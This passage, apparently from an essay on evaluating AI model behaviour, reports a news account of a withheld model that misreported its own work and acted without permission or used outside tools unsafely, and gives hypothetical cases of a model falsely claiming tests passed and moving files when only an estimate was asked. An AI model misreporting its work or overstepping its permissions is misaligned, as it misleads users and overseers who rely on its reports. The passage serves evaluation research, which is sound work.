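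The gap between style and conduct matters more now that models carry out long tasks by themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

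Suppose a model fixing a program reports, "I've corrected the error and run all the tests. Everything passes." If it skipped the tests, the report is false, but it has the same Biber features, hedges and discourse markers as a true one. Sorting answers by what they claim wouldn't separate the two either, because both make the same claim. Similarly, "I've moved your files to the new server" describes a job well done if the user asked for the move and a serious overstep if the user only wanted a cost estimate.

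Behavioral tests can distinguish these cases because they compare the report with a record of the model's actions and the instructions it received. A dishonest model might also write a little differently from an honest one, but to find out, researchers would first need a set of reports already checked against what the model did.
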